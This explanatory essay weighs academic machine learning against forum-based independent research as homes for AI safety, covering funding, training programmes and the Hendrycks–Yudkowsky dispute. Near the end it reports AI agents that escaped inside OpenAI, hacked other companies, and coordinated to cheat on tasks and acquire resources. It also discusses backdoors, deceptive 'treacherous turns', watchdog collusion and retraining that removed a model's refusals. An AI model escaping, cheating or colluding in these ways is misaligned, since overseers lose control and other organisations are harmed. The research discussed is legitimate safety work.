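# Should AI safety be built as an academic machine learning field or as forum-based independent research?

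## Where AI safety research is done and how the dispute arose

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Its best-known part, alignment, aims to make those systems pursue what people intend. Much of this research grew up on internet forums and in small nonprofits, when few academics were willing to work on it. From 2021 Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that safety should become an ordinary field of machine learning (the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data), with conferences, courses, shared tests and the prestige that attracts good students. Defenders of research on forums and in small nonprofits answer that the hardest problems are not yet suited to that approach. Many researchers now also think that serious safety work has to happen inside the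 companies that build the most capable models.

The answer affects funding and careers. Funders persuaded by Hendrycks will pay for doctoral students, workshops and university computing, while those who disagree will pay for individual stipends and for desks in Berkeley or London. The choice also affects who decides what counts as progress, and so what new researchers think the subject is.

### The settings

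Four questions tell the settings apart: who chooses the problem, who judges the result, who pays, and where the work appears.

| Setting | Who chooses the problem | Who judges the result | Who pays | Where the work appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Professor and student, within what grants allow | Anonymous conference reviewers; hiring committees | Universities, governments, foundations, company gifts | Conference papers, usually online beforehand |
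| Forum and independent work | The researcher, if a grantmaker agrees | Commenters, voters, the next grantmaker | Small philanthropic grants, savings | LessWrong, the Alignment Forum |
| Frontier developer | The company, with some latitude for staff | Colleagues, then legal, policy and communications staff | Investors and customers | Company websites, papers, or nowhere |
| Research nonprofit | Its leaders, in talks with funders | Funders and other safety researchers | Mostly philanthropy | Reports, papers, forum posts |

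Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Research nonprofits include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests those models. Independent researchers live on grants and have no post at a university or company. LessWrong is the discussion site of the "rationalist" community, and the Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot.

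These categories overlap. Company staff post on the Alignment Forum, professors run nonprofits, and most machine learning researchers put papers online before peer review. "Forum or academy" therefore mixes two separate questions, where researchers are employed and where their work is criticized. Someone can consistently prefer universities for employment and forums for criticism.

### How the field came to be outside universities

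Modern alignment research grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry about superintelligence an academic form with his thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) restated part of the worry as five practical problems about accidents in learning systems: avoiding side effects, preventing "reward hacking" (earning a high score by an unwanted trick), supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, exploring safely during training, and coping with conditions unlike the training data. Engineers could work on any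 of these problems without having a view about superintelligence.

The theorists, meanwhile, had the Agent Foundations Forum, which opened around 2015. Its successor, the Alignment Forum, launched in October 2018 after a test version that July, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Its founders wanted a place where leading researchers could talk and newcomers could join them. In 2021, Hendrycks and three co-authors published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a research agenda addressed to the machine learning community. In 2022, he argued for an academic field in the Pragmatic AI Safety posts, which he published on the forums.

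The separation arose partly because universities were unwelcoming. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that human extinction from AI was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old suspicion to what one feels toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." Her comments appear in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article on the field's institutions published by Transformer, whose primary funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of the nonprofits the article criticises. If Krueger and Saphra are right, the forums became important partly because universities excluded safety research. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot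 topic" in computer science departments, so it is fair to ask whether the field should still rely on forums.

### Access to frontier models

Universities today lack the computing hardware to train frontier models. According to the outlet Transformer, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI, and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that."

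The argument for working at a company is that the behaviours that matter most for safety are likely to appear first in the most capable models, which are closed to everyone but their developers. Outsiders get access late, so they are always studying older systems. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) puts the delay at months. It also counts AI assistance as an advantage of working at a company, since the median OpenAI researcher has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Chandar and Frazier stayed in universities, so they had no motive to flatter the companies' position. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind because she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) ("AI speeds up science and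 hollows out universities").

The obstacle is smaller than the cost of training suggests, though, because researchers can study a frontier model without training one. Much research needs only paid access to a released model, or a smaller model whose internals are public. Outsiders do lack access to the unreleased versions, training data and inner workings of closed systems, but a company job does not guarantee that access either. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models. The outlet found, however, that access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do, though the article gives no count. A young researcher choosing between a doctorate and a company job would therefore need to know what the particular team can use.

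### Company review of publications

Researchers who work at a company give up some control over what the public learns. Transformer reported that around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned to commercial products, they tightened the rules on what staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that expecting them affected which projects people started. A former OpenAI researcher also told the outlet that claims about how good AI will be face a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, recalled being "relatively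 well-insulated" from commercial pressure, though he suspected that staying insulated would be harder now.

This evidence is thin, consisting of a few recollections of one company, with the most critical of them given anonymously. But thin evidence is what one would expect if the complaint were true, because a project that nobody dares to start leaves no record. A conference reviewer can deny a paper prestige but can't stop its author from posting it online, whereas a company reviewer can keep it from being published anywhere.

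Publication figures for AI researchers in general are consistent with the complaint but don't prove it. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, an economics study that tracked about 42,000 AI researchers, found that those who moved permanently from academia to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year. Their patenting rose steeply, and their pay rose 63% relative to that of colleagues who changed jobs within academia. Either secrecy or ordinary product work would produce the drop in papers.

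### Where the academics went

Four professors who ran alignment research at universities give some idea of the pull.

Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both "Concrete Problems" and "Unsolved Problems". He is a professor at Berkeley and the founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* page. He was previously a research scientist at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), so he has worked in three of the four settings. Sam Bowman works on safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from New York University, where he led the Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. NYU (2026) still named him as one of the group's leaders in July 2026, when Microsoft gave the group $25,000. Krueger remains a professor in Montreal and has founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI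 risk, according to Democracy Now!'s *David Krueger* profile. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group.

Of the four, one has gone to a company, two have taken on nonprofit roles alongside their professorships, and one appears to work wholly within a university. All four kept their titles. Four well-known people are not a representative sample, and the field as a whole looks more tilted toward industry. According to Stanford figures cited by 爱范儿, new AI doctorates split about evenly between industry and academia in 2011, but by 2022 about 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. Holding both posts at once may also be getting harder. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors said that companies agree to such arrangements as often as before, while others said that the arrangements have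 declined.

Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Hendrycks had wanted AI safety to have enough prestige to attract people like Tsimerman. It now does, and in this case the company that hired him benefited.

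### A doctorate or a short programme

The traditional route into the field is a doctorate, which takes five years or more. According to Transformer, the average stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The main alternative is MATS, a twelve-week fellowship, largely in Berkeley and London, that places newcomers with mentors from companies and nonprofits.

MATS is now harder to enter than many doctoral programmes. For summer 2026 it received 2,210 completed applications and made about 120 offers, or one for every eighteen applicants, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. A language model removed applicants who were clearly below the required standard, and language models then graded the rest. In the track for experimental work, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and "soft skills" 15%. About 600 people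 then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. The mentors make the final decision on who enters, much as professors do in a doctoral programme, but many of these mentors work for frontier developers.

MATS funds its fellows generously. Those in the winter 2027 cohort get a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 for computing, and technical projects can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. MATS reports that over 80% of fellows then have the twelve-week programme extended by six to twelve months, at $7,680 a month. Of the alumni from before 2026, 75% now work in alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier notice, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and various nonprofits, and said that a tenth of the older alumni had co-founded organisations. These figures come from MATS itself. It rejects seventeen of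 every eighteen applicants, so many of those it admits would have found such work anyway. Comparing fellows with the applicants it only just rejected would better show the programme's effect.

AI Safety Camp is one of the cheaper programmes for training AI safety researchers. Its 2026 edition ran online from January to April, with 27 projects and an expected ten hours a week from each participant, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, which credits the camp's alumni with 10 organisations and 43 jobs. For an earlier camp of 130 people, AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary outside estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher it produced, which would be a low cost if the estimate is accurate. The camp's funding is still precarious. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked donors for at least $20,000 to run the next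 camp, and in late January 2026, with 41 days left, the appeal had raised nothing.

The choice between these routes depends heavily on when one expects very powerful AI. Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that superintelligence is about five years away if nobody intervenes. On that forecast, a student starting a doctorate would graduate just as it arrives. Hilton told Transformer that someone who expects the takeoff within two years will think that "we can't be standing around writing." The counterargument is that doctoral students do research from their first or second year, so their contributions don't have to wait for graduation. They also get years of training in judging evidence, which a twelve-week program cannot supply, and the freedom to pick a question that no company or funder has asked. If powerful AI arrives later than forecast, the field will also need people who can supervise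 others.

Many people take both routes. Doctoral-level applicants made up 20% of the MATS pool in the earliest cohort it analyzed and 28% three cohorts later. The recorded share then fell to 8% in summer 2026, but a quarter of that pool has no recorded education level, so missing data may explain the fall.

### Living on grants

Independent research depends on funders willing to make small grants to individuals. From 2017 the main such funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of the charitable network around effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. The LTFF's parent organisation, EA Funds, reports that the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m in total, or about $43,000 each. *A qualitative case for LTFF* estimated that $1m buys roughly ten person-years, so the average grant would pay for about five months of one person's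 work.

The fund closed in August 2026. Its departing lead gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*: other funders had arrived, the managers had better uses for their time, and grants to individuals caused the host charity legal trouble out of proportion to the grants' size. He had been adjusting what he would consider to suit the charity's operations. This is similar to the former OpenAI employee's complaint about publication review, and it shows that institutions constrain independent researchers too.

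Two funding channels have taken over from the old fund. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* began with about $1m, enough to pay for ten person-years by the old fund's reckoning, and typically gives grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors share evaluators, planned to pay out $15m to $25m to organisations and individuals in its first round. There is probably more money for this kind of work than there was two years ago, but a person living on it must win a new grant every several months from funds that can close. EA Funds notes that applicants who wait too long for an answer may settle for something safer, such as a PhD. These terms seem decent for someone entering the field but poor for someone who wants to work independently for a decade.

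### Who pays for the rest

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168m to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expected to pass $1bn in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The biggest single award, $160m, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70m over two years. Manifund, an open platform that suits individuals, made 234 grants totalling about $6m in 2025, according to estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

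Coefficient aims to make grants quickly. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, and $10m to help Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematicians in AI safety went through 12 days after the first conversation. This speed will seem sensible to someone who expects transformative AI within a few years. But it also means that two people can make a decision that a panel would make elsewhere, and Transformer complains that funders and researchers in this community live and work in the same handful of buildings.

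The British government's Alignment Project works more like a science council. Its first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might control AI systems, and physicists at Stanford trying to make training more predictable. Few of these people would have come to the subject through a forum, and the number of applications suggests that academic interest now far exceeds the money available. Total funding was £27m, less than a quarter of what Resolution received. OpenAI supplied £5.6m of it, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also among the backers.

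A second round was due in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. The *Bulletin* estimates that Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on university research, will give about $20m to AI safety this year, which is a fiftieth of Coefficient Giving's figure.

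## Hendrycks's argument for safety as an ML research field

Hendrycks's case started from a list of problems for machine learning (ML) researchers to solve. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorted these problems into four areas. Robustness means building models that withstand attacks and rare events, and monitoring means detecting misuse, errors and hidden behaviour. Alignment means giving models goals that reflect human values. Systemic safety covers the wider context in which people use AI, including insecure software and government decisions in a crisis.

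The paper contains little about how these problems relate to human extinction. Hendrycks explained the connection in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. The table pairs one research problem from each area with the danger he linked it to.

| Area | A research problem | The future danger it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Defend a model against inputs designed to fool it, including kinds of attack unknown in advance | A powerful AI exploits the errors in another model's estimate of what people value |
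| Monitoring | Find a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a well-behaved model misbehave | A "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop |
| Alignment | Build a system that scores highly in a philosophy olympiad, as a step towards one that finds faults in human goals | Powerful systems lock in the wrong values |
| Systemic safety | Use ML to find and repair weaknesses in software | Powerful models leak through insecure software and spread |

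A building's face-recognition system might work properly except for a backdoor that lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant a backdoor like this by adding doctored images to the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed contests in which one side plants backdoors and the other looks for them. A doctoral student can enter such a contest without any view about superintelligence, and a good detector might later help catch an AI that is hiding its intentions. In the Pragmatic AI Safety posts of 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, then a Yale undergraduate, called small, testable problems like this "microcosms".

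### The four premises

The comment and the posts together contain an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers can break the large safety problems into microcosms.
2. The ML community has the best record of solving technical AI problems of that kind.
3. The work needs thousands of people, more than the existing safety community can supply.
4. Those people will come for interesting problems and prestige, and philosophical argument won't bring them.

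Hendrycks concluded that safety should become a normal part of ML. He wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on it and to treat it at least as seriously as nuclear power plant safety. He also wanted them to start early. About 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, according to a report for the US Department of Defense that Hendrycks and colleagues cited. Starting early also leaves time to find flaws in solutions. Mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of the four colour theorem for years before one of them found the mistake.

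For the second premise, Hendrycks and Woodside pointed to protein folding, superhuman poker, colourised photographs and computer-generated art. ML researchers had managed all of these despite a system of conferences and citations that Hendrycks and Woodside conceded was far from ideal. They attributed the record to six habits, which they called ML research precedents:

- Researchers break long-term goals into microcosms that they can test.
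- Many people can work on the pieces at once and improve on one another's results.
- The field measures contributions objectively.
- It spreads its effort over a portfolio of priorities.
- Researchers have to convince anonymous reviewers that their work has value.
- Nobody succeeds without a long track record.

Hendrycks and his coauthors offered this approach as a complement to existing safety research. They also added conditions that ordinary ML lacks. Safety researchers should avoid capabilities externalities (making AI more capable in general as a side effect) and should attend to institutions and safety culture as well as algorithms. The argument leaves room for a few theorists working on forums, so the practical dispute is about where most of the new people and money should go.

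The second premise looks weaker when judged by ML's record on safety rather than its general successes, but it still holds because it only requires ML to have done better than the alternatives. Academics have worked for years on adversarial robustness, the problem of inputs designed to fool a model. Yet in the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that ML researchers otherwise regard as solved. MIRI, the leading home of the theoretical approach, tried to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, and by Yudkowsky's own account it failed.

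### Failures that weaker systems may not show

The first premise has drawn the most serious objections. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) Engineers can learn a lot from failures in weak systems, but once an AI is able to kill everyone, a bad enough failure would leave nobody to correct it. So what researchers teach an AI in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous conditions it never encountered in training.

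Yudkowsky doubts that it will, because he expects many problems to appear only at high levels of ability. For example, a system has to be fairly sophisticated before it can fool its programmers by pretending to be aligned. If this kind of deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, half of the problems will appear only after researchers can no longer assume that a system that behaves well is aligned.

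Yudkowsky does consider microcosms, though not by that name. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early and study them in the laboratory. For this to work, they would have to foresee and reproduce every really dangerous problem, and find solutions that still hold for the real versions. He says this "sounds possibly kinda hard". If researchers trained a weak model in a toy setting not to overthrow its makers, he would expect to get a patch that breaks in a superintelligence.

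Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reviewed about a dozen research plans in July 2022 and complained that most of them either assumed the hard part wouldn't arise or dealt with something else. The hard part, in his view, is a "sharp left turn" that he expects, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour doesn't. He compares this to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, but humans became clever enough to invent birth control.

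Soares made up most of the dialogues in his post, so they are poor evidence of what other researchers believed. But one exchange was real, and it best illustrates the dispute. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues had built a benchmark from pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the word always matched the expression, so the labels did not show which of the two a model was supposed to learn. In the unlabelled pictures, the word and expression sometimes clashed, as when a smiling face had "SAD" written on it. A good model would detect the ambiguity, form both hypotheses and ask a person which was right. Armstrong saw this as a small version of a large problem, since an AI whose understanding grows will have to work out which of several possible goals its makers meant. After many years in the area, he had concluded that researchers would now learn more from experiments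 than from philosophy or mathematics.

Soares thought the method was worth having but saw little connection with steering an AI after the sharp left turn. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two tasks to making a bridge safe and making an elevator safe. Nobody in the exchange doubted that the benchmark measured something, but they disagreed about whether it measured a piece of the problem they cared about. No score on the benchmark can settle that disagreement. Hendrycks had met the same difficulty when he collected comments on his own list. Some well-informed researchers dismissed alignment problems that others considered the most critical, and he included most of those problems.

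In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent researcher John Wentworth argued that humanity probably survives if people can handle alignment by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He concluded that effort should go mostly to the cases where this process fails. It can fail without any sudden jump in AI ability. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers rewards it for mistakes that people overlook, which makes the remaining problems harder to see. The process can also fail because nobody asks the right question. For example, someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, get one that works, and share the plans without ever asking whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb.

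Wentworth's argument assumes that somebody will do the iterating, but Hendrycks's complaint was that too few people were doing it. If a problem would yield to a thousand people's trial and error but only forty are trying, disaster happens even though iteration would have worked, and recruiting the other 960 would have prevented it. Wentworth also writes as if iteration either works or fails, but feedback varies in quality, and researchers can sometimes restate a hopeless-looking problem so that they can test it. His examples are still a good warning to benchmark designers, because a benchmark can only measure the failures its designers thought of.

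### Asymptotic reasoning and the comparison with security

Hendrycks and Woodside gave their general reply in the fourth post. They objected to what they called asymptotic reasoning: imagining an all-powerful opponent and rejecting any safety method it would beat. They pointed out that defences improve too, so safety depends on how attack and defence compare at a given time and how fast each is improving. Large companies, however much they want profits, don't generally hire hitmen to kill their competitors' leaders, because governments watch and punish them. AI watchdogs might restrain other AIs in a similar way.

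Hendrycks and Woodside modeled their approach to AI safety on security engineering. Security engineers use RSA, an encryption method central to the internet, although nobody has proved it unbreakable. They add layers of protection until an attack is not worth carrying out. Hendrycks and Woodside treated extinction risk the same way, as a probability that each improvement can lower. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe cuts failures by a factor of ten, even though it does not eliminate them.

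This is a fair criticism of anyone who demands a proof of safety, but it only partly applies to Yudkowsky. He says he doesn't demand one, and that he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks in probabilities, but he expects the safeguards to fail together. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten. If their failures are independent, one act in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same trick fools all of them, one in ten does.

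Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged a version of this worry, that AI watchdogs might collude with the systems they watch, and wanted research to make collusion less likely. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to collude anyway. The comparison with security also doesn't cover the critics' concern, because security engineers learn from break-ins, while the critics worry about one that nobody would survive to learn from.

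### The factual disagreement that remains

The remaining factual question is whether safety methods developed on weaker systems will keep working once systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks's argument requires that enough of them do for the gains to add up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rapid gain in ability to break many of them at about the same time.

Researchers can test part of this by developing a fix on one generation of models, leaving it unchanged, and seeing whether it holds on the next. The results would favour Hendrycks if fixes carried over for a long run of generations, and his critics if many failed suddenly. But no such experiment can test the final step, and Soares wrote that, on his view, researchers should not expect much more advance evidence than they already have. One of the researchers Soares had caricatured replied that he gave Soares's view a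 probability of perhaps 20%. If that estimate is roughly right, it would make sense for some people to work on the sharp left turn and for many others to work on problems they can test.

Events in 2026 slightly support the first premise. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. Swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In 2022 Yudkowsky had suggested that some problems, such as an AI seeing a real chance to overpower its makers, might first appear only in fully dangerous systems. The 2026 agents fell well short of that, but they escaped, cheated and colluded without killing anyone, so researchers can now study such behaviour directly. The support would be stronger if the safety methods of the time had prevented the incidents.

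MIRI has shifted its main effort away from technical research. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep today's safe applications. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The governance team has also written six papers for an international conference, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), so even harsh critics of Hendrycks see some use in conferences.

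MIRI's objection is therefore a poor argument for forum research over ML research. Soares guessed that, at the pace of the previous decade, the theoretical work he respects would take a century to produce the understanding alignment requires. Someone who accepts his whole argument should probably conclude that AI development has to stop, whether safety researchers work in academic ML or on forums.

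### How many people the work needs

Hendrycks wanted thousands of researchers because he expected safety to come from many small improvements, which a few people devoted to existential risk could not produce alone. He also thought a larger community would make safety methods cheaper, so companies would adopt more of them. Hendrycks and colleagues added that regulators can set stricter rules when ready-made solutions exist.

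Soares also wanted more people, but spread across largely unrelated approaches. He would start to think the odds might be favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred such approaches to the central problem, even if he doubted each one. Yudkowsky thought that adding people would not help a field that cannot recognise progress, and that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise.

This premise is now more dated than the others. AI agents like those that Chandar and Frazier described at OpenAI seem well suited to making small improvements on a fixed test, so human researchers may matter less for this work than they did in 2021. They probably matter more for choosing the problems, checking the agents' results and persuading the rest of the field to use those results.

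### Prestige, persuasion and the unstated risk

The fourth premise shaped how Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote. They avoided the term "AGI", because most academics would not consider research devoted to it, and they left existential risk implicit or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside explained that much of the academic audience would not have been open to a full discussion. They gave no figures, but Krueger's and Saphra's memories of the period are consistent with this explanation.

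Surveys suggest that researchers are now more open than this. In 2023 AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The survey also defined safety research broadly enough that someone could favour it without caring about extinction.

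In a study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as power and self-preservation. Many experts seem to accept the general worry without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

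Researchers can also agree with a worry about AI without working on it. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented them with the main arguments for existential risk from AI. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is quite a lot for one conversation, but most did not report changing their work. In a smaller study, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to about 30 ML researchers, who tended to prefer technical pieces by other ML researchers to philosophical ones. Both results fit Hendrycks's view that philosophical argument is a weak way to recruit, but neither study tested whether prestige works better.

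Even if prestige attracts researchers, they may work on a different problem from the one Hendrycks had in mind. For example, two researchers can both say they work on adversarial robustness. One worries about altered road signs and defends a vision model against small changes to an image. The other worries about a powerful AI gaming a learned measure of human values and needs defences against unknown kinds of attack from an opponent with an enormous budget. Hendrycks and Woodside reported in 2022 that many people worked on adversarial robustness but had underexplored the long-term threats. They also reported that only a handful were working on making AI systems averse to gaining power, which they considered at least as important. The 2021 paper had mentioned power-seeking only once, in passing.

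Soares had this pattern in mind when he complained about newcomers who study some local feature of current systems and call it alignment. Yudkowsky more harshly accused the field of choosing problems where people can appear to succeed and publish a paper.

Hendrycks explained his motive at length within a year of the 2021 paper, but on the forums, where most readers already shared it. ML researchers who read only the paper had less information for deciding which future attacker to defend against. Leaving the risk unstated was probably sensible in 2021, when naming it could put readers off. Now that most of the researchers surveyed accept that catastrophic risks deserve concern, an author risks little by naming the danger and can help others choose the right version of the problem.

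## What the Center for AI Safety built and how its results are measured

The Center for AI Safety set out to attract machine learning researchers to safety with interesting problems and prestige, as Hendrycks had proposed, and added free computing, courses and prize money. It kept good counts of participants and their papers. It is much harder to measure whether any of this made AI safer, and some of the best evidence of that difficulty comes from the Center's own researchers.

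### The programmes and their output

The Center's computing cluster, opened in February 2023, addressed the most practical obstacle to university research by giving safety researchers free use of 256 GPUs. That is far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to study or retrain a smaller open one. By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers, which had over 4,000 citations in total (Center for AI Safety, 2024). In a user survey reported a year earlier, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster (Center for AI Safety, 2023). Labs that receive free computing have a reason to rate it generously, but this is one of the few figures on what would have happened without the cluster.

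The research varied in how directly it addressed catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute cluster* page lists a lie detector for language models and a demonstration that a few hundred dollars of retraining could leave Meta's Llama 2 refusing fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. It also lists a method for detecting Android malware.

The Center reported these results for its other programmes:

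| Programme | Output |
|---|---|
| Online course, Introduction to ML Safety | About 100 participants in 2023 |
| Textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, with an online course | Published December 2024; 240 course participants |
| Philosophy fellowship | A dozen philosophers for seven months in 2023; 21 papers |
| Conference socials | About 300 researchers at each of two events in 2023; over 200 in total at two in 2024 |
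| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, 2024 | 51 submissions, 34 accepted |
| Trojan detection contest, 2023 | Over 125 teams, 3,400 entries |
| SafeBench, a prize for new safety benchmarks | Nearly 100 submissions; $250,000 shared by eight winners |

Some of these programs have ended or shrunk. The Center replaced MLSS, an earlier summer course for undergraduates, with the online course. SafeBench ended in 2025, according to the Center's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from Stanford, won one of its three first prizes of $50,000, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. The Center's form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to everyone in April 2025, and by that September only holders of Schmidt Sciences grants could apply. The Center's *Work overview*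 of November 2026 still lists the cluster, the textbook and two introductory courses, but not the philosophy fellowship, which seems to have run only once.

These figures support Hendrycks's view that ML researchers will take up safety research if someone offers them problems, computing and a venue, but they are little evidence of reduced risk. A paper reduces risk only if it leads somebody to build or use AI differently, and a few of the Center's results come closer to this. The American and British AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release by Anthropic with HarmBench, the Center's standard test of whether attackers can get a model to comply with harmful requests. In a contest with prize money, attackers needed about 20,000 attempts to break a model that the Center had trained with its "circuit breakers", which interrupt a harmful answer as the model forms it. HarmBench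 and the circuit breakers both came from the Center's own research rather than from the newcomers it recruited.

### A large literature with other priorities

A normal academic field of AI safety already existed in some form. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two databases for papers that combined AI terms with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from influential papers added 117. After reading them, the reviewers kept 383. The number of papers published each year had grown steadily since 2016.

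Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data, and the second largest with lack of monitoring. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained the questions that forum researchers care about most, including whether an AI would let people correct it and whether a superintelligence could be contained. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh welcome this variety. They argue that tying AI safety to extinction puts off researchers who could contribute, and that the field belongs with aviation safety and other engineering disciplines.

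The review can't be used to judge the Center's work, because its search ended on 1 November 2023, nine months after the cluster opened. It also left out the forums. But it is relevant to what Hendrycks was asking for, because a field can have hundreds of peer-reviewed papers, grow every year and still give the least attention to the dangers that made him want it. A count of papers would not show this, so the Center needed a measure that accounted for topic.

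### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center commissioned models that tried to measure its results. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines it as a year of full-time work, done in the present, by a research scientist of average ability for the ML community and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The models scale other work against this baseline. A professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans (another name for backdoors) counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Work done a year from now counts 20% less than work done today, because people who join a young field early have more influence on it.

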